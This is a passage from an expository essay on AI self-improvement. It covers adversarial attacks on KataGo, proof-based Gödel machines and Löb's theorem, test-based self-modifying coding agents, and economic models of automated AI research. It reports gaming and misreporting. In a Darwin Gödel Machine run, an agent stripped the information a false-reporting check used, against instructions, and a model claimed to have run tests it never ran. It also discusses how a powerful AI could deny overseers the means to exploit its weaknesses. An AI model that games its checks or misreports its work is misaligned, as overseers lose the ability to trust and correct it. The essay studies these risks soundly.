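At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find the saving move in each of five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

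The adversary wins by building a small group that looks doomed and letting KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then slowly encircles the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A person at KataGo's normal level would easily see the danger and save the ring.

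The adversary beats a program that beats professionals, but it plays poorly in ordinary games. It lost to a novice on the research team and earned a beginner's rank over more than 2,300 public games on a Go server.

People can also use the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from records of the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then on the server, a customised KataGo. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players used it against several other top programs.

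### Three attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. After about five months of this training, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the retrained program. Using a slightly different ring, the adversary won 47% of games against the program at 4,096 visits.

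Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two more defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first defence was nine rounds of training, in each of which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. The second was to train a new program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have learned a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

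| Defence | New attack | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" | 91% at 512 visits |
| The same version | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Positions from both attacks added, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring with a small inner group | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
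| The same program | Ring with many exposed stones | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Each attack on a KataGo version used 5% to 26% as much computing power as the program it defeated. The transformer program is an exception because it had received little training and its attacker carried over a great deal from earlier runs.

The defences made attacks harder, and each worked well against the attacks it had trained on. In the arms race, learning to resist the adversaries took only about an eighteenth of the computing power used to train them. But the resistance did not carry over to the next variation of the attack. A person would see all the rings as the same problem, solved by capturing the inner group before the ring runs out of liberties. Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo still had not learned a concept that amateurs pick up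 easily, even after many examples in which that concept decided the game.

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could fix, or so many misjudgements that attackers could always find a new exploit. The results fall somewhere between the two. Most of the new attacks were versions of the ring attack, but the gift attack was different. In it, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stops it from capturing one back, even though its network receives information about which moves that rule forbids.

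These tests do not show that today's KataGo has the same weakness. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, when KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger design. Wang and colleagues also thought it plausible that, with much more training on such positions, finding an attack would eventually take too much computation.

### How the error survives

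Self-play training reduces a program's average error over the positions that its own games reach:

average error = Σ d(s) × e(s)

Here d(s) is how often self-play reaches position s, and e(s) is the size of the program's error there. A huge error hardly affects the total if d(s) is tiny, and large rings are normally very rare in Go.

For the same reason, the error barely affects the program's rating. Suppose a fatal ring appears in one of every 10,000 games between equal players, and the program always loses those games instead of winning half. Its average score falls by 0.005 percentage points, or about 0.03 Elo points, which is too little to show up in an ordinary rating. But the program loses nearly every game to an opponent who builds a ring each time.

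Self-play can also reinforce the error. Both sides use the same network, so if it wrongly rates a ring as safe, neither side is likely to attack it. The ring survives, its owner wins, and the value output is trained to rate the position as good. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes the general problem of training a network on targets produced by its own imperfect play. The paper checked self-play against known perfect answers and counted positions where the player to move should have lost but won.

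The program learns to estimate its chance of winning from the same games that teach it to choose moves, so its estimates are no more reliable than its moves in these positions. In 250 games against the adversary that used the passing trick, KataGo without search always put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only three. The adversary's network, which had trained on such games, predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of them, and it won 98.8%. A neural network can therefore evaluate these positions accurately if its training includes enough of them. Unlike the language models that overrate themselves on everyday programming tasks, a Go program may be well calibrated in ordinary play and badly wrong only in positions like these.

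More search helps less than one might hope, because the network decides where to search. On its own turns, KataGo explores the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α × π(c) × √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions explored after that move, π(c) is the policy output's probability for it, and S(x) and S(c) are the numbers of positions explored so far from the current position and from the move. The constant α sets how much the program explores. If the network does not detect the danger to the ring, the saving move gets a low π and no advantage in V, so the search mostly explores other moves. In a sample of ten lost positions, KataGo found a winning move in eight with 500,000 visits and in none with 1,600. But the adversary adapted to deeper search by setting slower traps, which averaged 8.4 moves from the decisive mistake to the capture instead of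 6.4.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Beyond the Board* suggests that this delay is the real cause, because the collapse is too far ahead for the network to detect. The delay probably contributes, but the ring shape matters too. Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the colour of a single stone, without changing the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position very differently.

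Self-play is the most likely cause of these weaknesses, but this has not been confirmed. The convolutional design is an unlikely explanation because a transformer-based program was also vulnerable, though Tseng and colleagues allow that deep learning in general might be the cause. The rarity of rings in self-play games cannot be the full explanation, since KataGo kept losing to new rings after training on many old ones.

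### Stronger programs can be easier to trick

A program whose rating rises is doing better in the games it usually plays, but it may also have gained a new vulnerability. Partway through its training, the adversary won consistently against strong versions of KataGo playing without search, while its win rate against a much earlier and weaker version fell. The weak version seemed to escape the trap by accident. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them saved its stones. Stronger versions had learned not to waste moves this way, and so lost that protection.

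Choosing successors by playing strength could remove a repair. The version of KataGo that had been through the nine-round arms race resisted the original ring attack much better than the original KataGo did. But when both used 4,096 visits, the original won 66% of their games, a lead of about 115 Elo points. A self-improving system that kept whichever version won more games would have discarded the more resistant one.

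### Beyond Go

Go should be one of the easier places to remove blind spots. The rules define winning exactly, so a program cannot succeed by corrupting its own goal, and each player has a limited set of legal moves. An AI system that improves itself through research or software work has no such fixed test, and self-play is less reliable there. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) warns that when one side of the game sets problems for the other, the setter may have a dominant strategy if it has enough freedom. More self-play could then take the system further from useful work. The paper also cites the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. The mathematically best reply is to accept any positive offer, but people often reject unfair ones, so a program trained only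 against itself could learn to deal badly with people.

In another respect, Go may exaggerate the threat from blind spots. KataGo's weakness stayed hidden through about three years of public use, and finding it took a million training games. An ordinary user could have relied on the program for a lifetime without losing a game because of it. If a self-improving system's work stayed as predictable as a normal game of Go, its rare errors might matter as little.

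But self-improvement changes the work an AI does, since a successor may use new tools, write unfamiliar code or run experiments that its predecessor never tried. This new work can expose its blind spots even when no opponent is looking for them. And if one task in 10,000 triggers a fatal error, a system that completes 100,000 tasks will make that error about ten times. Unlike a loss at Go, which doesn't carry over to the next game, a faulty change to a training program can remain in place for every later version.

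### When a blind spot protects people

Knowing one weakness let Pelrine reliably beat a Go program that no person could beat by normal play. This also gives some reason for hope, because people might be able to use a known weakness to stop an AI system that became dangerous. The attempts at defence suggest that such weaknesses can be hard to remove.

This protection depends on people finding the weakness first and keeping it secret. After Wu added positions from the ring and gift attacks to KataGo's training, the win rate of that ring attack fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games. A system that controlled its own training could make the same repair once it had seen an attack. People would then need to have another attack ready, and finding one would require a copy of the system to practise on and a great deal of computing power, both of which a powerful system might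 deny them. Criminals or a rival AI could also use any weakness that people left unrepaired.

People who know about a system's blind spot could also use that knowledge to check its work rather than defeat it. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if there is no point at which an ordinary skilled person could step in and consistently do much better. KataGo fails this test, since even an amateur can answer the attacks correctly almost every time. A human supervisor could therefore prevent some disastrous mistakes that a superhuman program would make. But the definition assumes an all-knowing observer who tells the person when to step in. A real supervisor would have to know which positions to distrust, and KataGo's own estimate would not help, because it would still show a 99% chance of winning.

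## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and the software around it, called the scaffold. KataGo could not edit the program that trained it, but an agent that can write software can also rewrite its scaffold. The classic proposal is to keep a rewrite only if the system has proved that it is an improvement. The systems that researchers have built instead rely on test scores to decide which rewrites to keep.

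### Changing only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program works on its task, using whatever method the designers gave it. The other part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the possible rewards and the program's own code. It generates proposed rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof that making it now is better than leaving the program as it is. When a proof succeeds, the program carries out the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher.

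"Better" means a higher expected total reward over the rest of the program's life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each step, t is the present step and T is the last one. The value of leaving the program alone includes the value of any better rewrites it might find later, so a proof has to show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search. This is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the available resources.

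This is the strictest form of self-assessment, but it is only as reliable as its axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that such an agent must assume probabilities for how the world behaves, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

The machine must also ignore every improvement that it cannot prove. Some proofs would take too long to find, and others do not exist. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system relying on proof will miss infinitely many real improvements. In the paper's simplest model, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on a given input, and 0 otherwise. To prove that a new program beats an old one, the system must prove that the old one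 scores 0. That can require proving that the old program runs forever, and no proof system can prove this for every program that runs forever.

### Why a successor's proofs are hard to trust

Another difficulty arises when the successor will also make decisions by proof. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed it in a 2013 paper on tiling agents. An agent "tiles" if it builds a similar or slightly better version of itself, which builds another, and so on, according to *Tiling agents*, an entry on the forum LessWrong. The original agent wants assurance that all its successors will keep to its goal.

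Suppose that the agent and its successor use the same axioms, and that each acts only after proving that an action serves the goal. The agent cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, because it does not know what they will be. It needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action serves the goal.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
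3. Every action the successor takes will therefore serve the goal.

The agent cannot establish step 2. Since both use the same axioms, step 2 amounts to a claim that the agent's own proofs are always right, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out proving this. Write T for the formal system, T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the statement that φ is provable in T. Löb's theorem is then

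if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

If the system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it can already prove φ. A system that could prove this implication for every statement could prove every statement, including 0 = 1, so its proofs would be worthless.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and means "if ψ is provable, then φ is true". If ψ is provable, then φ is provable too, because T proves both ψ and the fact that ψ is provable, which together imply φ. Suppose that T also proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true". Then T can prove that if ψ is provable, φ is provable and therefore true. This is what ψ states, so T has proved ψ. Since ψ is provable, so is φ.

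An agent can still approve a successor that uses weaker axioms if its own axioms are strong enough to prove the weaker ones sound. But each successor in such a chain has less reasoning power than the one before.

The obstacle does not show that the successor will reason badly. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent cannot affirm the soundness of its own reasoning before the change either. It also reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and all keep at least a set level of deductive power. Another option is to forbid the machine to rewrite certain parts of its code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about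 themselves in this way, and proposes two logics that avoid this. Nobody has used such a method to approve changes to a large language model, because researchers cannot yet describe such a model's behaviour in axioms.

### Tests in place of proofs

The first well-known system to apply Schmidhuber's idea to language-model agents dropped the proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats five steps:

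1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring.
2. **Find a weakness.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. **Edit.** The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test.** The child tries 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On the harder benchmark, the best performers go on to 200.
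5. **Store.** The child joins the archive if it still works and can edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent with score a and n working children has the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets about 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent that it has not yet explored.

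Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, which consists of exercises in several programming languages. They compared the full system with three versions that each lacked one feature.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
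| No archive, latest working agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The third row is the most informative about recursion, because the agents in that run improved but the agent that edited them did not. The run still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so letting improved agents make the edits accounts for at most the other 11. Even that is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%. On SWE-bench, a full run cost about $22,000 and the comparison run about $10,000.

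The archive mattered more, because without it a bad edit handicapped every later one. Bad edits were common, since only 51% of the children in the full SWE-bench run could still edit a codebase. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate gains would have eliminated that lineage.

The best agent scored 30.7% on the complete Polyglot benchmark, compared with 38.0% on the subset used in the search. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the subset was not simply easier. The search probably picked an agent that happened to suit those tasks. Anyone who chooses the best of many agents by a noisy score will tend to overestimate the winner. The standard error on 60 tasks is about 6.5 percentage points at a true success rate of 50%.

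The agents made sensible engineering changes to their code. They learned to view part of a file, to replace a particular passage instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Some of these gains carried over to other models. The scaffold that evolved on SWE-bench with a different model raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score there from 19.0% to 59.5%. The scaffold that evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

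The underlying language models stayed frozen throughout, and the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions might rewrite their own training scripts, which would be far more expensive. The experiment shows agents improving their own scaffolds within limits set by a model that people built.

### Raising the score without fixing the fault

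In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the system could fix a false-reporting problem. When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes claimed to have run tests that all passed, though it had run none. They ran the system for 150 rounds and used an automatic check for false reports to score how well each agent prevented them.

One agent reduced the false reports without tampering with the check and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. It had removed information that the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave that information alone, so it still made false reports but the check no longer detected them.

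A system that kept the top scorer would have chosen the second agent. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when they didn't. It can happen without any intent to deceive, because a search that rewards high scores will favour any edit that produces one. People discovered the problem by reading the changes preserved in the archive.

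The incident also exposes a weakness in the earlier proposal to improve in small steps and restore backups. The archive held the backups, but the score did not indicate that the system needed to be restored.

### Good agents are not always good ancestors

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that solves more coding tasks is also better at improving agents. This is reasonable because both are programming work, but an agent with an uneven capability profile could be good at one and mediocre at the other. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They define an agent's metaproductivity as its capacity to produce good descendants, and compared it with the measures that self-improving systems use to choose parents.

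For the measures used by the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, both based on an agent's own benchmark performance, the correlations with metaproductivity ranged from 0.27 to 0.44 across the two benchmarks. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one. Wang and colleagues' own estimate reached 0.78 and 0.63. It pools the results of an agent and everything descended from it, a group that biologists call a clade:

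estimate = tests passed by the whole clade / tests attempted by the whole clade.

The following invented figures show how the two methods can disagree.

| | Agent's own tests | Descendants' tests | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 of 10 passed | 8 of 40 passed | 28% |
| Agent B | 4 of 10 passed | 26 of 40 passed | 60% |

A search guided by present scores ranks A higher, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine ranks B higher. The clade estimate should have some advantage, because it uses evidence from descendants that the other measures ignore. For a new agent with no descendants, it uses only the agent's own results.

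The system chooses parents partly at random, so a branch with few tests can still be chosen. It also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one. It tests agents one task at a time and can stop working on an agent that keeps failing. On SWE-bench Verified, it found an agent that scored 56.7%, better than both earlier systems, and used 2.38 times less computing time.

Other work also suggests that current scores are a poor guide to which parent will produce the best descendant. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) had agents search for better algorithms for training language models, choosing three parents in each round. In 11 of 21 rounds, the best descendant did not come from the highest-scoring parent. Picking one of the three at random would have missed the best parent in about 14 rounds, so picking by score was at most slightly better, and with so few rounds even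 that difference could be luck.

Wang and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of metaproductivity would be enough to reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that its value is its average benchmark score, and that finding proofs requires no resources. The first two assumptions limit what the result implies about safety. A clade full of agents that cheat on the benchmark would have high metaproductivity by this definition.

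Better estimates of how well an agent's descendants will perform reduce the effort spent on unpromising lines of descent. This makes a sustained loop of self-improvement more likely, but it doesn't make any single change safer.

### What the 2026 systems add

Later systems get more information from each failure. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines base each edit on one agent's record on one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lets an agent compare its records on two tasks, or compare its record with that of an agent from another line on the same task. Suppose a failed task depends on ten features of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. An agent that picks a feature at random has a one in ten chance of finding the fault. If a second failure has the same cause and depends on only two of those ten features, the chance rises to one in two.

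This system raised a fairly small Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9% with the same scaffold. Ord expects gains from redesigning a scaffold to run out soon, and these results show that the gains can be very large before then, at least on tasks with clear right answers. Scores this high also leave little room to measure further progress on this benchmark.

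A second change lets the system edit how it improves itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns failures into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (2026) combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that proposes changes into one program, and the system can rewrite all of it. This also lets it work outside coding, where skill at the task may have little to do with skill at self-modification. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) revises its improvement method less often than its task skills, and evaluates the method by the average gain of the most recent descendants because a single result is too noisy.

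These designs come closer to recursive self-improvement than a fixed editor does, but people still control important parts. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the main experiments with hyperagents keep the tasks and the outer procedures for selection and evaluation fixed. It recommends comparing any such system with one whose improver is frozen while the search continues, to show whether gains come from a better improver or from more searching. A different Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, describe a system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine that does let evaluators evolve. It changes them together with the agents within limited periods to keep the target stable. An evolving test could be harder to exploit, but it could also drift away from what people want.

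Cost has held the method back. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) found that the gains from agents designed by other agents rarely justified the extra cost of designing and running them. If an agent cost $22,000 to develop and saved 50 cents per task, it would need 44,000 tasks to break even. A large AI company could easily reach that number, and a scaffold that works with several models spreads the cost further. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a cheaper approach, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task instead of searching at length beforehand.

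### Safety can decline while skill improves

Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their main experiments, which they ran in isolated environments with time limits. Agents that retrain their own models have given more cause for concern. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) measured the safety of language models and agents before and after they trained on data or tasks they had generated. Every model tested with self-generated data became less safe. Measurements during the process suggested that each step of self-training weakened the original safety training a little more.

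A plausible cause is that the training rewards success at the tasks and does not reward preserving anything else. The result concerns changes to weights, so it does not show that editing a scaffold has the same effect.

Gradual losses of safety can pass a test that looks strict. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and each round lowers this by one percentage point. If the developer rejects only successors that fall two or more points below their predecessor, every round passes, and after 30 rounds the model refuses only 68%. If the developer had compared each successor with the original model instead, it would have rejected the second one. A smooth decline like this is easy to detect, but only if the developer measures safety and keeps the early results.

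### What repeated testing can miss

Replacing proof with tests made self-modification practical and gave up the guarantee. How much that matters depends on the number of changes and on what the tests fail to notice. If 1% of accepted changes carry an undetected defect, and the defects are independent, the chance of at least one among 100 changes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

After 300 changes it is about 95%.

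Repeating a test helps when each run has an independent chance of finding the fault. If a test detects a fault half the time, five such runs will all miss it only about 3% of the time. But no number of runs will find a fault that the test doesn't cover. A system and its checks can share the same error, as they did when KataGo misjudged rings of stones.

| Runs of the same test | Missed, if each run catches it half the time | Missed, if the test cannot see it |
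|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 3% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 100% |

A shared cause also concentrates defects in fewer projects. If there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the test lets a defect into all 100 changes, and there are no defects otherwise, the average is still one defect per project, but 99 projects out of 100 have none and the other has 100. Dozens of successful projects would give a developer little warning of that outcome.

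Even a fault that the test can reveal may be too rare to appear. If it affects 1% of tasks, a sample of 60 tasks has a 55% chance of including none of them. It takes about 300 tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and that confidence applies only to tasks like those in the sample.

Moser and colleagues show that every automatic check misjudges some program. They construct a program that runs the check on itself, then fails if the check approves it and succeeds if the check rejects it. Randomizing the check does not solve this. But the program needs enough time to run the whole check, so a time limit on each candidate rules it out. With such a limit and a finite list of candidates, a system can try them all and reliably find any improvement in the time-limited score.

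That score can still rise while real ability falls. In another of their constructions, an agent starts out solving every task correctly but too slowly to count. Each change makes it fast enough on one more task but makes it fail another altogether. The figures for ten tasks are as follows.

| Changes accepted | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved given enough time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
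| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The test approves all five changes, and the agent loses half its real ability without any cheating. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal this loss at once. A longer limit would not have exposed the agent that disabled the check for false reports, because that test had stopped measuring the fault. A person found the fault by reading the code. The mathematical limits apply only to fully automatic checks, so they don't rule out human review. But a person can read only so many changes, and a faster loop produces more of them.

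## Uneven automation of AI research and its bottlenecks

Self-modifying coding agents get better at work that a program can score. Much AI research can't be scored this way, because it requires deciding which ideas to test, what evidence would settle a question and when to abandon an approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote them to grade the results, a method called shadow evaluation. The agents could not look up the findings or remember them from training, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

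### Two papers, two rejections

The human authors had submitted both papers to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data, before the correct answers are available.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and further credit for experiments on rented chips. It could hand work to subagents and send its drafts to several AI reviewers.

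The agents did nearly all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the agent software. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those the human authors had started with.

But the agents gave up on those hypotheses too soon. The one working on personality traits had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The one working on the alarm ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally new one, although it had more than 100 hours left. It wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, tested it on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data, and dropped it when the test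 failed, so they ended up with their least interesting ideas.

The agents failed to fix their work in response to criticism. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

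The graders gave the papers 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) out of 6. They objected to the choice of data, unclear writing, and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. The second agent, for example, tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no internal signal could work.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which found more realistic data but otherwise failed in similar ways. It spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. They also tested AI-driven improvement on a small scale by asking another model, Claude Fable 5, to fix the scaffold after some pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the real problems.

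Two questions are too few to show how agents would do across AI research. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to deliver a paper, which may have pushed them towards negative results. The human authors had far more time and computing power, though the agents' unspent budgets suggest that more money alone would not have helped. Stronger models have come out since.

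It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Companies may make substantial progress by improving scores on well-defined tasks, and agents have already beaten human experts at some of these tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model.

### How the slowest part limits the whole

In an essay about the study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then

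overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project used to take people 100 weeks, and AI works 50 times faster than they do.

| Share done by AI | AI's part (weeks) | People's part (weeks) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 5 | 14 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 1 | 34 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0 | 50 |

When AI does 80% of the work, the 20% left to people takes up 93% of the remaining time. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise the overall speed-up only from 4.6 to 5, while extending its share to 95% of the work would roughly triple the speed-up. An uneven capability profile therefore slows recursive self-improvement, however capable the AI is at its best tasks.

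By the same arithmetic, the last skills to be automated are very valuable, especially if the AI is already far ahead of people at everything else. If it works 1,000 times faster than people, automating the last 1% of the work raises the overall speed-up from 91 times to 1,000 times. Someone who watched only the overall pace would have little warning of that jump.

Companies have a strong incentive to find those skills. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that tasks which still need people become economic bottlenecks, which raises the pressure to automate them. Developers might use the AI reviewers to train research judgment. If the reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could reward a model for research that the reviewers rate highly, much as they now reward it for code that passes tests. The shadow evaluations do not show whether the reviewers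 can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

### When one input can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that people must still do all the work that isn't automated, but real research is more flexible. Teams can choose experiments more carefully when they are short of computing power, or run more experiments when they are short of good ideas.

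Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, research needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the other. Between 0 and 1, more of one input helps, but output has an upper limit if the other stays fixed. Above 1, either input alone can raise output without limit.

Tadepalli works out the ceiling for a model in which AI can do a share α of research tasks and only people can do the rest. With L human researchers and unlimited AI labour, the most research they can produce is

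L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

The table sets L to 1, so each figure is a multiple of what people could do alone. Tadepalli takes the value σ = 0.61 from an existing economic model. The last column replaces unlimited AI labour with the equivalent of 50 extra researchers for each person.

| Share AI can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 | 50 AI researchers per person, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
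| 80% | 5 | 62 | 25 |
| 95% | 20 | 2,200 | 49 |
| 99% | 100 | 134,000 | 51 |

With no substitution, the ceiling when AI's share is 80% is 5, as in Amdahl's law. Moderate substitution raises it to 62, so a few missing skills matter much less. But a limited supply of AI labour then becomes the bottleneck. In the last column, raising AI's share from 95% to 99% adds almost nothing, because there are only 51 researchers' worth of labour in total.

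### Will experiments run short of computing power?

Economic models of self-improvement are usually built to study whether progress could keep speeding up with a fixed stock of chips. Testing new ideas takes computing power, and if research cannot advance without more of it, even perfect AI researchers would get stuck.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine this case by assuming an AI that can fully replace human researchers. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

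dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

K is computing power for experiments, and L is research labour, which grows as better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. F combines the two inputs with elasticity σ. The exponent φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as algorithms improve, λ allows for duplicated effort, and θ is a constant.

If σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps F, and an explosion requires φ to be above 1. They find this implausible because a constant team of people could then have set off an explosion without any AI.

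One estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When salaries rise relative to the price of computing power, a firm that can easily substitute computing power for employees will buy much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was σ = 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

However, as leading models grow, useful experiments may have to grow too. Counting experiments near the size of the leading models, instead of raw computing power, lowered the estimate to −0.10. The model behind the estimate does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero would mean that extra AI researchers achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

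The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every firm always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also insecure, because in one of their checks, a different way of calculating computing prices lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1.

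### Does AI need to get broader or cheaper?

Tadepalli's model focuses on labour and leaves out the computing power used for experiments. Many earlier models treat the quantity and quality of labour as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so the model separates capability (the share of tasks AI can do) from efficiency (the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power).

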